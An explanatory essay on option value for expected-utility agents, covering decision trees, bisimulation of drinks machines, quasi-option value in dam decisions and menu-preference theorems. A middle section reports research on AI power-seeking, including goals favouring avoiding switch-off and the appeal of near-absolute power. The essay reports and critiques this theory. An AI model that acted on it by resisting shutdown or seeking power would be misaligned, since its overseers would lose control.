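# Option value for an expected-utility agent: an end in itself or only a means

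## What does it mean to value an option as an end or as a means?

Option value is how much having further choices open adds to the worth of a situation for an agent. A traveller who pays extra for a ticket she can change is paying for option value, and so is a firm that leases a building it could have bought. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent maximizes expected utility. It gives each possible outcome of an act a number, called its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total. Such an agent has a reason to value open options because it may later want to use them. The dispute is over whether that is the only reason, or whether some agents rightly value an option for its own sake, even one they will never use.

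Anna and Ben drive home from the same office along the same coast road. They leave at the same minute, meet the same traffic and park at the same time. A second road, through the valley, is open to Anna all evening but closed to Ben, though neither of them thinks about it. One can hold that the two drives are equally good because the same things happen on both, or that Anna has something of value that Ben lacks.

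### The world as a tree

A world model is an agent's description of the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what happens next. It can be drawn as a tree that branches at choice points, where the agent picks the branch, and at chance points, where the branch is random. Anna's tree has a choice point at the junction outside the office, where she picks the coast or the valley, and a chance point along the coast, at a bridge that may be clear or flooded.

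A trace is the full sequence of states and actions that actually occurs, a single path through the tree. Skalse and Abate (2024) call it a trajectory in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. The menu is the set of options open to the agent at a given point, so Anna's menu at the junction has two entries and Ben's has one. The branching structure is the layout of choices and chance events, which determines what could still happen at each point. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in every situation it could meet, including those it never meets. For example, "take the coast road, and if the bridge is flooded, turn round and take the valley road" is a policy even if the bridge isn't flooded.

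The world model and the policy together determine the probability P(t) of every trace t. A utility function over traces gives each trace a score U(t) that depends only on what happens in that trace, not on what could have happened instead. The agent's expected utility is the sum of P(t) × U(t) over all traces.

The comparison between Anna and Ben requires a model that records the driver's location and actions, and represents the condition of the valley road only in the menu. If a landslide closed Ben's valley road, a model detailed enough to record the landslide would give Anna and Ben different traces. Much of the later argument over options depends on how freely one may move facts from the menu into the description of a state.

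### Means and ends

A thing has instrumental value because of what the agent expects it to lead to. It has terminal value if the agent's utility function counts the thing itself, with everything it leads to held fixed. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the difference with a man whose sister has pneumonia. He assigns utility 1 to her survival and 0 to her death. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not, so giving her the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it has 0.3. Penicillin does not appear in his utility function, so if he came to believe that it causes pneumonia, it would lose all its value to him, though his utility function would not change.

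Yudkowsky stresses that utility belongs to outcomes and expected utility to actions, and that confusing the two is, in programming terms, a type error. This error is easy to make when discussing options. Someone may go out of her way to keep a road open because she has worked out that an open road leads to better outcomes on average, even if her utility function gives no value to open roads themselves.

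Suppose that on the drive home, getting back by the coast road is worth 10, turning back at a flooded bridge and getting home through the valley is worth 8, and a night in the car is worth 0. The bridge floods with probability 0.1. Ben's drive is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Anna's is worth 9 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8 because the valley road is open to her. The open road therefore has an option value of 0.8, all of which comes from the traces in which she uses it. If the probability of a flood were 0, the option value would also be 0. Backward induction, which plans from the last choice to the first, produces this kind of option value.

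To test whether an agent values options as an end, we can hold the probabilities of all traces fixed, change only the menus, and see whether the agent still has a preference. If the bridge never floods and both drivers are certain to take the coast road, every trace has the same probability in Anna's model as in Ben's. The sum of P(t) × U(t) doesn't include the menus, so it is the same for both drives whatever the scores are, and an agent with a utility over traces must be indifferent. An agent that still prefers Anna's drive has a modal value, a terminal value that depends on what could happen as well as what does.

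The word "modal" comes from philosophy. Skalse and Abate explain it by contrasting the categorical claim that nothing travels faster than light, which describes what actually occurs, with the stronger, modal claim that nothing can travel faster than light.

The same-traces test is easy to misapply. If Anna knows about the valley road, she may drive more calmly, and her calm is part of what happens, so the two traces no longer match. To keep them the same, we can suppose that neither driver knows whether the road is open and that somebody else ranks the two evenings. The unused option must also have no chance of being needed. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flood gives the valley road some instrumental value, and real people can seldom rule out a chance that small. A person who values an option she says she will "never" use may therefore be right to value it as a means, because she might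 need it.

Philosophers' older terms for ends fit options awkwardly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake", as though the two phrases meant the same. *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value*, an entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, treats "intrinsic" and "terminal" as synonyms. But *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) describes a way to distinguish intrinsic value from final value. Intrinsic value, in the sense that goes back to G. E. Moore, depends on a thing's internal properties, while final value is the value a thing has as an end. If Anna's drive is better because another road was open, the improvement depends on something outside the drive as it took place, so it cannot be intrinsic in Moore's sense, but it can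 still be final. "Terminal" is the safer word here because it doesn't specify where the value comes from.

### How many options, a way back, and who decides

People who praise open options can mean different things. Optionality depends on how many options there are, or how varied they are. A second lane on the coast road adds to the number of options but hardly to their variety. Reversibility depends on whether the agent can return to where it was. Autonomy depends on whether the agent decides for itself, without interference.

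Optionality, reversibility and autonomy are distinct, and an agent can have one without another. A driver at a roundabout with five one-way exits has several options but can't turn back after taking one. In a dead-end lane, he has only one way forward but can return the way he came. A taxi passenger at the roundabout has five roads ahead but no autonomy if the driver won't take instructions. Optionality and reversibility can also conflict, since a driver who insists on always being able to turn round has to give up the roundabout's five exits.

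Each kind of option value can be a means. To check whether it is also an end, we can remove an option without changing the trace and see whether the agent minds. For example, a road might close that the driver was certain not to take, the road behind her might wash out when she never turns round, or a guard at the junction might be ready to stop her from turning left on an evening when she turns right. An agent may mind the guard but not the washed-out road, so the answer for one kind of value does not settle the others.

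Reversibility is the case stated most clearly in the technical literature. Skalse and Abate consider the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its start state. An agent can obey this without ever going back, because it only has to preserve the ability to return. If the instruction were instead to return, a trace of the agent's behavior would show whether the agent had followed it.

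### The drinks machine

Computer scientists have long studied the difference between what happens and what could happen, because two systems can produce the same record of actions and still treat a user very differently. Their standard example, due to Robin Milner, is a machine that sells tea and coffee. *Library-Grade Modal Logic* (Girlando and Montesi, 2026) uses two versions of it. The open machine takes a coin and then lets the customer choose tea or coffee. The rigged machine silently selects one of the drinks when the coin goes in, and then offers only that one.

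With either machine, the customer may pay and get tea, or pay and get coffee, and then start again with another coin. Van Glabbeek (1990), in *The Linear Time*, defines two processes as trace equivalent if exactly the same traces are possible in both, and Tribastone's lecture slides, *Formale Spezifikation und Verifikation*, give the two drinks machines as a trace-equivalent pair. Traces in this literature list only actions. The machines' traces still match when states are included, provided that the state after the coin is described as "paid, nothing served yet" in both.

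Bisimulation is a stricter way of matching. It pairs states of one model with states of the other so that every step from one can be copied from its partner, and the two states reached are again a pair. In the notation of Noll and Thiemann (2025), in *Concurrency Theory*, a relation ρ between processes is a bisimulation if, whenever P and Q are paired:

- for every step from P to some P′ by an action α, there is a step from Q to some Q′ by the same α, and P′ and Q′ are paired;
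- for every step from Q to some Q′ by an action α, there is a step from P to some P′ by the same α, and P′ and Q′ are paired.

The drinks machines fail this condition after two steps. Suppose their starting states are a pair. The rigged machine takes a coin and moves to a state with only tea. The open machine has to match that step, and its only way to take a coin leads to the state with both drinks. So the tea-only state and the both-drinks state must also be a pair. But coffee can follow only from the second, so they cannot be a pair.

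Girlando and Montesi have a computer-checked proof of the result. They also express the difference in modal logic with the sentence "after every coin, tea and coffee both remain possible," which is true of the open machine and false of the rigged one, although the two machines have identical lists of traces.

None of this is yet a reason to value open menus for themselves. Tribastone considers a user who wants only coffee. The open machine always serves her coffee, while the rigged machine may take her money and offer only tea. If coffee is worth 1 to her, tea is worth 0, and the rigged machine offers each drink half the time, the open machine is worth 1 and the rigged one 0.5. She has good reason to prefer the open machine even though she cares only about what she drinks, because it lets her make the coffee trace certain. Trace-equivalent machines have the same possible traces, but an agent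 may not be able to give those traces the same probabilities on both machines.

The same-traces test requires replacing her with a customer who likes both drinks equally and decides by tossing his own coin. Tea and coffee then each come up half the time at either machine, so each trace has the same probability at both. If he still prefers the open machine, he values the menu itself.

Van Glabbeek orders eleven ways of matching processes, from trace equivalence, the coarsest, to bisimulation, the finest. One of the intermediate ways is especially relevant here. He imagines an observer who watches a process through a display that shows each action as it occurs. The display also has a row of lamps, and whenever the process pauses, a lamp lights up for every action that could come next. The observer now records both the actions and the sets of available actions, which van Glabbeek calls "menus".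 With the lamps, the observer can tell the open machine from the rigged one.

Two decision problems can offer the same menus at every step and still differ in something an agent might value. For example, a customer might pay a vending machine, press its only button, and receive one of two drinks. In one version the coin determines the drink, and in the other the button does. The customer faces the same menus in both versions, first the coin, then the button, then a single drink. But after the customer inserts the coin, only one drink is still possible in the first version, while both are possible in the second. This difference doesn't matter to an agent that cares only about the options in front of it, but it does matter to one that cares about how much of the future is still undecided. Matching decision problems for the second kind of agent therefore requires comparing more than their menus.

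*Generalizing determinization from automata to coalgebras* (2013) notes the common complaints that trace equivalence, at one extreme, is often too coarse and bisimulation, at the other, is sometimes too strict. Van Glabbeek asks which equivalence suits which application rather than looking for a single correct one. For an agent with goals, the suitable equivalence depends on its utility function.

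Bisimilar models must match in their branching but can differ in size. Noll and Thiemann show that an endless chain of states, each leading to the next by the same action, is bisimilar to a single state that loops back to itself. Models with very different levels of detail can therefore allow exactly the same possibilities. To suit an agent's world model, the matching must also preserve probabilities, which van Glabbeek leaves aside. If autonomy matters, the steps also need labels for who takes them. Without those labels, a shop assistant who picks the drink after the customer has paid counts as equivalent to the open machine, because the same steps are possible in both cases.

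### When the model changes

This becomes pressing when an agent learns that its world model was wrong. Its utility function refers to states of the old model, which the new model may not contain. Goal translation means restating the utility function so that it applies in the new model. A natural way to do this is to match histories, giving each trace in the new model the score of the corresponding trace in the old one.

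Suppose a customer believed she was using the open machine and learns that it is the rigged one. If she cares only about coffee, matching histories works well. "Paid and got coffee" still scores 1, and the new model correctly shows that she can no longer count on it. Now suppose she also gave half a point to having both drinks on offer once she had paid. In her old model, both were always on offer after she paid, so every history with a purchase included the half point. Matching histories gives that half point to purchases at the rigged machine too, so her translated goal treats her wish as satisfied even though only one drink is ever on offer there.

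Matching by bisimulation would avoid this mistake. But the old state in which she had paid and could have either drink matches no state in the new model, so the matching alone gives her no score for the states she will be in.

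## Why would a planner that cares only about what happens pay to keep options open?

A customer who gives half a point of utility to having both drinks on offer values the menu itself. Most people who pay for flexibility don't need to value it that way. An agent that scores only the course of events will still give up more for one menu than for another, because the menu affects which courses of events it can bring about and how reliably.

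### Planning from the end

Backward induction turns scores on traces into prices for situations. Take a finite tree and write the score U(t) at the end of each path. Then work back toward the start, giving every earlier point a value V by two rules:

- At a choice point, V is the highest value among the points the agent can move to.
- At a chance point, V is the average value of the points that may come next, weighted by their probabilities.

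The V at the start is the highest expected utility that any policy can reach, and the best policy takes the highest-valued branch at every choice point. The maximum of a list never falls when the list gets longer, so a free extra option can't reduce the value of a choice point, and it raises that value if it is better than all the old options. The agent can therefore be willing to give something up to keep an option open, even though its utility function has no term for flexibility.

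Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works this out for decision trees in general. A policy applied to a tree produces a lottery (a probability distribution over final outcomes). Each position in the tree is worth as much to the agent as the best lottery it can still get from there. If we count each trace as an outcome, two positions that offer the same lotteries are worth the same to the agent, even if their menus look different.

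The argument assumes that the agent can rely on its later self. Tarsney's agents are certain that their utilities will stay fixed and that they will keep maximizing expected utility. A smoker who expects to give in may be right to pay someone to lock her cigarettes away, because the option to smoke lowers the value of her evening. An agent unsure of its future tastes can treat them as another chance event, but its behavior is then harder to interpret.

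### Umbrella or sunglasses

A woman leaves her house with either an umbrella or sunglasses. Rain and sun are equally likely. She has a good day, which scores 1, if she has the umbrella in the rain or the sunglasses in the sun. Otherwise she has a bad day, which scores 0.

In the first model, she has to choose one item before she knows the weather, so backward induction averages over the weather before taking the maximum over the two items. The umbrella is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ and the sunglasses are worth the same, so the maximum is ½.

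In the second model she sees the weather first and then picks an item from a stand by the gate. The better item gives 1 whether it rains or the sun shines, so the average is 1. Being able to choose late is therefore worth ½ to her, and she should pay any fee below that for it.

If the traces record the step, the item and the result, but not the weather, both models have the same four:

- step, umbrella, good
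- step, umbrella, bad
- step, sunglasses, good
- step, sunglasses, bad

All four traces remain possible in the second model, because nothing stops her from carrying an umbrella in the sun. The models differ in the probabilities she can give them. When she commits early, a good day has probability ½ whatever she does. When she chooses late, she has four policies, leaving aside coin tosses. She can always take the umbrella or always take the sunglasses, each of which is worth ½. She can also match the item to the weather, which is worth 1, or mismatch it, which is worth 0. Choosing late is valuable to her because it adds the matching policy, and the mismatching policy it also adds does her no harm because she won't choose it.

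If she had to pick by tossing a coin at the gate, each trace would have probability ¼, the same as if she had tossed it at home in the first model, and choosing late would gain her nothing. The whole ½ is instrumental value because it comes from using the late choice to have more good days.

### When an open choice is worth nothing

A longer menu can be worth more simply because the added item is better, and this needs no uncertainty at all. Postponing a choice among the same items is a different matter. Suppose that waiting costs nothing and that the agent will learn some fact s before it acts. Write V(a, s) for the expected utility of action a once the agent knows s. Waiting is worth the average, over everything the agent might learn, of the best V(a, s). Committing now is worth the average V(a*, s) of the single action a* that does best overall. The option value is the difference:

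Σ P(s) × [max over a of V(a, s) − V(a*, s)]

The bracket is never negative, because the best action after learning s is at least as good as a*. The sum is therefore zero only if a* remains a best action after every s that can occur. This happens when only one s is possible, so the agent has nothing to learn, or when the agent learns something but would choose the same action whatever it learned.

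Suppose the woman gets a forecast instead of seeing the weather at the gate. The forecast is right 80 percent of the time, whether rain or sun is coming. With even odds of rain, following the forecast gives her a good day with probability 0.8, so waiting for it is worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If she instead lives in a town where it rains on 90 percent of days, taking the umbrella every day gives her a good day with probability 0.9. After a forecast of sun, the probability of rain is still 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69, so she takes the umbrella anyway. The same forecast is now worth nothing to her because, although she learns from it, it never changes what she does.

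Free information can't hurt the planner if she uses it well. Tarsney explains that she can always ignore what she learns and act as she would have without it, so free information can only add to the lotteries she can get. The statistician I. J. Good proved a well-known theorem to the same effect in 1966.

If there are no chance events and the agent controls every step, backward induction uses only the rule for choice points, which takes the maximum over the options. The maximum of several maxima is the maximum of everything under them, so the value of the model is the highest score U(t) among its possible traces. Trace-equivalent models therefore have the same value, and trace equivalence preserves everything that matters to this agent's plans. For example, a diner who picks a starter and then a main course does as well as one who orders both together, as long as the kitchen will serve every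 combination in either case.

This holds only if the agent has full control over what happens, which the coffee drinker lacked at the rigged drinks machine. At the other extreme, if the agent makes no choices, the traces and their probabilities determine the value. An agent with a utility over traces needs to know the branching structure only when both its choices and events outside its control affect what happens, because the branching then determines what it can know when it chooses.

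### Quasi-option value

Economists arrived at the same formula while studying whether to develop wild land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, pointed out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis goes wrong when a project is irreversible and its effects will be better understood later. The value this analysis leaves out became known as quasi-option value.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets it out in a model with two periods. A decision maker can preserve an ecosystem in the first period and choose again in the second, or alter it in the first period and have no choice left. Between the periods she learns the true value of an uncertain quantity θ. If u(x, θ) is the second-period benefit of choosing x after preserving the ecosystem in the first, then

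quasi-option value = E[max over x of u(x, θ)] − max over x of E[u(x, θ)]

where E is the average over θ. The first term is the average of the best and the second is the best of the averages. In the umbrella example they are 1 and ½.

Suppose a government can dam a valley now, later or never. A dam yields 2 in the first period if it is built now, and 12 in the second period whether it is built now or later. An undammed valley yields nothing in the first period and either 20 or 0 in the second, with even odds, depending on whether a rare plant there turns out to contain a useful drug.

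| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 2 + 12 = 14 |
| Never build | ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10 |
| Wait, then decide without news of the plant | the better of 10 and 12 = 12 |
| Wait, then decide with news of the plant | ½ × 20 + ½ × 12 = 16 |

An analyst who treats the decision as now or never values the dam at 14 and the wild valley at 10, a surplus of 4, and builds. But waiting is worth 16 with the news and 12 without it, so the quasi-option value is 4. Traeger adds what he calls the simple option value, the gain from being able to build later even without news, which is 12 − 10 = 2. His rule is to build now only if the now-or-never surplus exceeds the sum of these two values. The surplus is 4 and the sum is 6, so the government should wait.

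A positive quasi-option value doesn't always favor waiting. If the dam yielded 5 in the first period instead of 2, the quasi-option value would still be 4, but building now would be worth 17 and the government should build at once. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use a different measure, taken from finance. They compare the best the government can do when it may build now or later, and will learn in between, with the best it can do when it must decide now or never. The difference is 16 − 14 = 2 in the original example and zero with the more productive dam. A claim that an option is worth a certain sum therefore needs to specify the comparison behind it.

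The value of the news to the government is a separate quantity. With no prospect of news, the government would build now and get 14. With that prospect it waits and gets 16, so the news raises the value of the whole decision by 2. *Information and the concept of option value* likewise shows that quasi-option value is distinct from the value of information in the overall decision.

An OECD text on cost-benefit analysis lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as the conditions for quasi-option value. If the dam in the example were reversible, so that the government could remove it at no cost and get the valley back intact, the government would build now, collect 2, and still choose the better use once the news came in, for a total of 18. Waiting would only lose it the first period's income.

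The case for caution is less clear when development comes in degrees. *Information and the concept of option value* warns that some of its conclusions need modifying in that case. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect of irreversibility on investment holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails when the decision maker is very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. The effect does hold if information is worth more to a more flexible decision maker. So a planner that expects to learn shouldn't keep more options open without first working out whether it will be able to use what it learns.

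### Do most goals favor open options?

So far each agent has had a known goal. A literature on artificial intelligence asks what an onlooker can predict without knowing the goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study agents that collect a reward R(s) in each state s and discount each later step by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The discounted sum of rewards along a path is one kind of utility over traces. They define the POWER of a state as

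POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of s under the best policy for a given reward function, and E is an average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the factor in front keeps the measure finite as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a POWER of ½, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can stay, or move to one other state and stay there, has a POWER of ⅔, the average of the better of two draws.

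This is again an average of the best attainable values, taken over possible goals instead of possible weather. But no agent in the model is unsure of its goal or values POWER for its own sake. Each agent takes the branch that suits its own goal, and it is the onlooker who averages over the goals.

Turner and colleagues define what "most" goals favor by taking a reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room and settle in one of two corners, and is patient enough that only its final state matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states. The off state gets the 3 in two of them and a corner gets it in the other four, so four of the six goals favor entering the room. In general, if one state's options include a relabeled copy of another state's options,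 at least as many of the shuffled goals give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less. Under further conditions on how the branches connect, moving toward the larger set of options is also optimal for at least as many goals as moving toward the smaller set.

A move that leads to more POWER isn't necessarily optimal for most goals. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one move leads to a state with a POWER of ¾ and the alternative to a state with ⅔, yet the first move is optimal for only a third of goals. This can happen because POWER is an average over goals, so large gains for a few can outweigh small losses for many. Turner and colleagues also caution that their theorems cover optimal policies in finite models, and that trained systems are rarely optimal.

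Tarsney drops the discounted rewards and lets the agent have any utility function over final outcomes, drawn at random without favoring any outcome over another. If one branch offers every lottery that another offers and more, the agent is more likely than not to take it. For example, choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses late offers every lottery that choosing early does, and more. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will strictly prefer the larger set and accept some loss or risk to get it. Money and energy may come close to meeting this condition, since they help with almost any goal.

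Real choices seldom fit either condition, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict, for every pair, which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first branch lets the agent rule out one outcome and get each of the other three with probability ⅓. The second lets it raise one outcome to probability ½ and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that scores three outcomes 1 and the last one 0 gets 1 from the first branch and ⅚ from the second. An agent that scores one outcome 1 and the rest 0 gets ⅓ from the first and ½ from the second. The first agent does better by avoiding the worst outcome and the second by raising the chance of the best one, so neither branch offers more options in a sense that should matter to both.

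The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility agent could be in a better position, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that the theory predicts more about agents with a real chance of such power than about agents in a world of many rivals, where power is harder to gain and achieves less.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions the counting itself. He replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most goals favor going there. But a sensible agent would give Dreamland's states similar scores because they are all much alike, and then we can't predict what it will do from the number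 of states. Thorstad also objects to treating every shuffled goal as a realistic possibility. A person who scores helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had the two scores reversed, and adding more crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

These objections count against predicting an agent's behavior from the shape of its world model alone. They don't affect backward induction, because an agent that knows its own goal doesn't need to count options. Such an agent values Dreamland at the score of the best trace it can have there, so if all those traces score the same, the thousandth state adds no value. The theorems also don't support the claim that options have terminal value, because the goals they average over reward states or outcomes, not unused options.

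### Short horizons and wrong models

How accurately backward induction values an option depends on how far ahead the planner looks and how good its model is. Keeping an option open often means giving something up now for a later benefit, and a planner that doesn't look far enough ahead misses the benefit. A government that considers only the first period compares 2 from the dam with 0 from the wild valley, so it builds the dam. Turner and colleagues find the same effect in the extreme case where γ is 0. The agent then cares only about the reward in the next state, so if rewards have the same distribution in every state, a branch with many later options is no more likely to be optimal than one with few.

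A wrong model can also make a planner undervalue an option, however far ahead it plans. If Anna leaves floods out of her model of the drive home, she'll value the valley road at 0 instead of 0.8 and refuse to pay even a small toll to keep it open.

Options can also look better in a model than they are in practice. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can go left, where it can reach two final states, or right, where it can reach three. But two of the three on the right each require one particular action out of 10^(10^10), and an agent learning by trial and error will almost certainly never find them. Formally, the right has more POWER, but this agent has more usable options on the left. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER that depends on the policies an agent can find and rises as the agent learns.

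An agent that knows its horizon is short, or suspects that its model omits things, has good reason to follow a rule of thumb that favors flexibility, such as adding a fixed amount to the value of any plan that leaves a usable way out. Designers sometimes build a similar bonus for future tasks into an artificial agent's objective. If Anna knows that her model misses some hazards but can't say which, she could add 0.8 for a second road and make the right choice about the toll without thinking about floods.

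Such a bonus corrects an estimate, and she should drop it once the estimate no longer needs correcting. When she learns about the floods and adds them to her model, backward induction values the valley road at 0.8 without the bonus. If she kept the bonus as well, she would give up as much as 1.6 for a road that improves her expected evening by 0.8. That would be a mistake if she cares only about how she gets home, but not if she also valued the open road as an end, at 0.8.

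## Can behaviour show that options are valued for themselves?

Suppose an onlooker sees Anna pay a toll of 1.6 to keep the valley road open, although the open road improves her expected evening by only 0.8. Her payment fits three explanations. She may value the open road as an end, she may have counted one benefit twice, or she may believe that the bridge floods one evening in five instead of one in ten, which would make the road worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 to her purely as a means. Economists have studied how far choices like Anna's can reveal their motive, first with theorems about choices among menus and later with experiments on people.

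### Flexibility as uncertainty about taste

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers an agent that picks a menu today and a single item from that menu later. His theorem concerns only the choice of menu. A ≿ B means that the agent finds menu A at least as good as menu B, A ≻ B means that it finds A strictly better, and A ~ B means that it is indifferent. The menu A ∪ B contains every item that is on A or B.

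An agent that already knows what it will want can rank each menu by its best item. The best item on A ∪ B comes from A or from B, so A ∪ B is exactly as good as the better of the two. A customer who knows she will want coffee sees no difference between {coffee} and {tea, coffee}. Kreps drops this requirement, so that {tea, coffee} can be strictly better than {tea} and also strictly better than {coffee}. He keeps two axioms:

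- If A contains everything on B, then A ≿ B. Extra options never hurt.
- If A ~ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ~ A ∪ B ∪ C for every menu C. If the items on B add nothing to A, they add nothing to a longer menu that includes A.

For a finite set of items and a complete, transitive ranking of menus, these axioms hold exactly when there is a set S of states and a utility U(x, s) for each item x in each state s, such that the agent ranks menus by

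V(A) = Σ over s in S of [max over x in A of U(x, s)]

This has the same form as the value of waiting for news in the umbrella example, except that the states are the agent's own future tastes instead of kinds of weather. If the states are equally likely, V ranks each menu A by the expected utility of choosing from it once the agent knows what it wants. A preference for longer menus then looks like uncertainty about future tastes.

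The states come from the ranking, and the agent need never have thought about them. For every menu A, short of the full one, that any further item would improve, we construct a state in which each item on A is worth −w and everything else is worth 0. A menu B then loses w in that state only if all its items are also on A. By setting the sizes of the losses one at a time, from the best menus down to the worst, we can reproduce any ranking that obeys the two axioms. For a customer who likes {tea} and {coffee} equally and {tea, coffee} more, this gives one state in which tea disappoints her and one in which coffee does, so it describes her as unsure of her tastes even though we used only her ranking of menus. With w = 1, each single-drink menu scores −1 and the longer menu scores 0.

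### An agent that counts its options

Now take an agent that ranks menus purely by how many items they contain. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu axiomatized this rule in 1990 as a measure of freedom of choice. The agent obeys Kreps's first axiom because it never minds an extra item. It obeys the second because it is indifferent between A and A ∪ B only when everything on B was already on A. Kreps's theorem therefore applies to it, and we can write down suitable states directly, one for each option:

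| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cocoa | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The menu {tea, coffee} scores 1 in the first state, 1 in the second and 0 in the third, for a total of 2. Each item on a menu adds 1 in its own state and 0 in the others, so V(A) is the number of items on A.

The same ranking therefore describes two different agents. One has no preference among the drinks and likes having more of them on offer. The other will crave exactly one of the three, with equal probability, and doesn't yet know which. They rank every pair of menus the same way and may also pay the same amounts for them. If the first agent values each option at 20 cents, the second will pay the same if satisfying its craving is worth 60 cents. So choices among these menus can't show whether an agent values options as an end or as a means.

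Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, use the counting rule to show that even the second description isn't unique. It also fits an agent whose future tastes never include a tie:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Coffee | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cocoa | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Every menu of one drink now scores 3, every menu of two scores 5 and the full menu scores 6, so longer menus still score higher. None of the tastes in this table appears in the first table. Kreps's theorem allows us to describe the agent as uncertain, but it doesn't determine what the agent is uncertain about.

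### Lotteries on the menu

To narrow down the possible tastes, Dekel and colleagues let menus include lotteries as well as sure things. One menu might offer tea and a mystery cup that is equally likely to hold coffee or cocoa. A longer menu adds a second mystery cup that is equally likely to hold tea or coffee.

An agent with the first table's tastes gets 1 from the shorter menu when it craves tea, 0.5 when it craves coffee and 0.5 when it craves cocoa, for a total of 2. The second mystery cup never beats what it already has, so the longer menu is also worth 2. With the second table's tastes, the shorter menu is worth 2 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.5. The new cup raises the score in the second state from 1 to 1.5, so the longer menu is worth 5. An agent that prefers the longer menu therefore can't have the first table's tastes. Dekel and colleagues prove that the set of future tastes is essentially unique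 if each taste obeys expected utility theory. Their basic result requires only that the agent's ranking of menus be continuous and nontrivial, and that the agent be indifferent to gaining the ability to randomize over the items on a menu.

This last condition does expose an agent that crudely counts every lottery as one more option. Such an agent would value being able to randomize, since a coin with adjustable odds turns two drinks into infinitely many lotteries. But an agent that values options for themselves could more sensibly score a menu by adding up the best chance it allows of getting each drink. The shorter menu above allows a chance of 1 for tea and ½ each for coffee and cocoa, so it scores 1 + ½ + ½ = 2. This is the same calculation as for the agent with the first table's tastes. If an agent is uncertain, lotteries can identify what the states must be, but they can't show that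 it is uncertain.

### When fewer options can be better

Kreps's first axiom excludes the smoker who pays someone to lock her cigarettes away. Dekel and colleagues accommodate her by letting some states count negatively towards a menu's value. In those states she will crave a cigarette and choose it if she can, but today she would rather not get it. Gorno (2016), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, obtains a similar formula for menus without lotteries while relaxing both of Kreps's substantive axioms. In an earlier version with the same title, Gorno (2010) stated the result in its most general form, which is that every preference over the menus from a finite set has an additive representation if the agent may want both flexibility and commitment.

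For example, someone may hold that a choice is only a real one if there are at least three things to choose from. She is indifferent between {tea} and {tea, coffee}, but prefers {tea, coffee, cocoa} to {tea, cocoa}. This breaks Kreps's second axiom, since adding coffee does nothing for the shorter menu and improves the longer one. Her ranking nevertheless fits the formula

V(A) = (number of drinks on A) − (number of pairs of drinks with at least one member on A) + 1

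Each drink has its own state, as before. Each pair of drinks adds a state in which she would be equally satisfied with either one, and in which her satisfaction lowers the menu's score. A menu of one drink scores 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, a menu of two scores 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 and the full menu scores 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. This is an odd account of someone who just thinks that a menu offers no real choice unless it has at least three drinks, but it fits all her choices between menus.

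The same method works for any number of items n. There are 2ⁿ − 1 menus and as many such states, one for each group of items that might satisfy a craving. By giving each state a suitable positive or negative weight, we can match any list of menu values. A formula of this kind can fit any ranking of menus, so finding one that fits an agent's ranking is no evidence that the agent is unsure of its tastes.

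Gorno concludes that the lotteries in Dekel and colleagues' model do not further restrict choices among menus without lotteries, though they can if more axioms are added.

### Tying the states to the weather

One remedy is to require that the states be facts an observer could check. In *Preference for Flexibility from Incomplete Resolution of Uncertainty*, Lu and Rommeswinkel (2022) let the agent choose a menu together with the information it will have when it picks from the menu. They attribute any remaining preference for flexibility to facts about the world that the agent expects to learn by then.

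In their model, if two menus together are strictly better than either alone, there must be some event such that the first menu alone is as good as both if the event occurs, and the second alone is as good as both if it doesn't. An announcement of whether the event has occurred must also be worth nothing to the agent, because the agent will already know. The woman who picks between an umbrella and sunglasses at the gate meets these conditions, with rain as the event. She is content with the umbrella alone if she is told that it will certainly rain.

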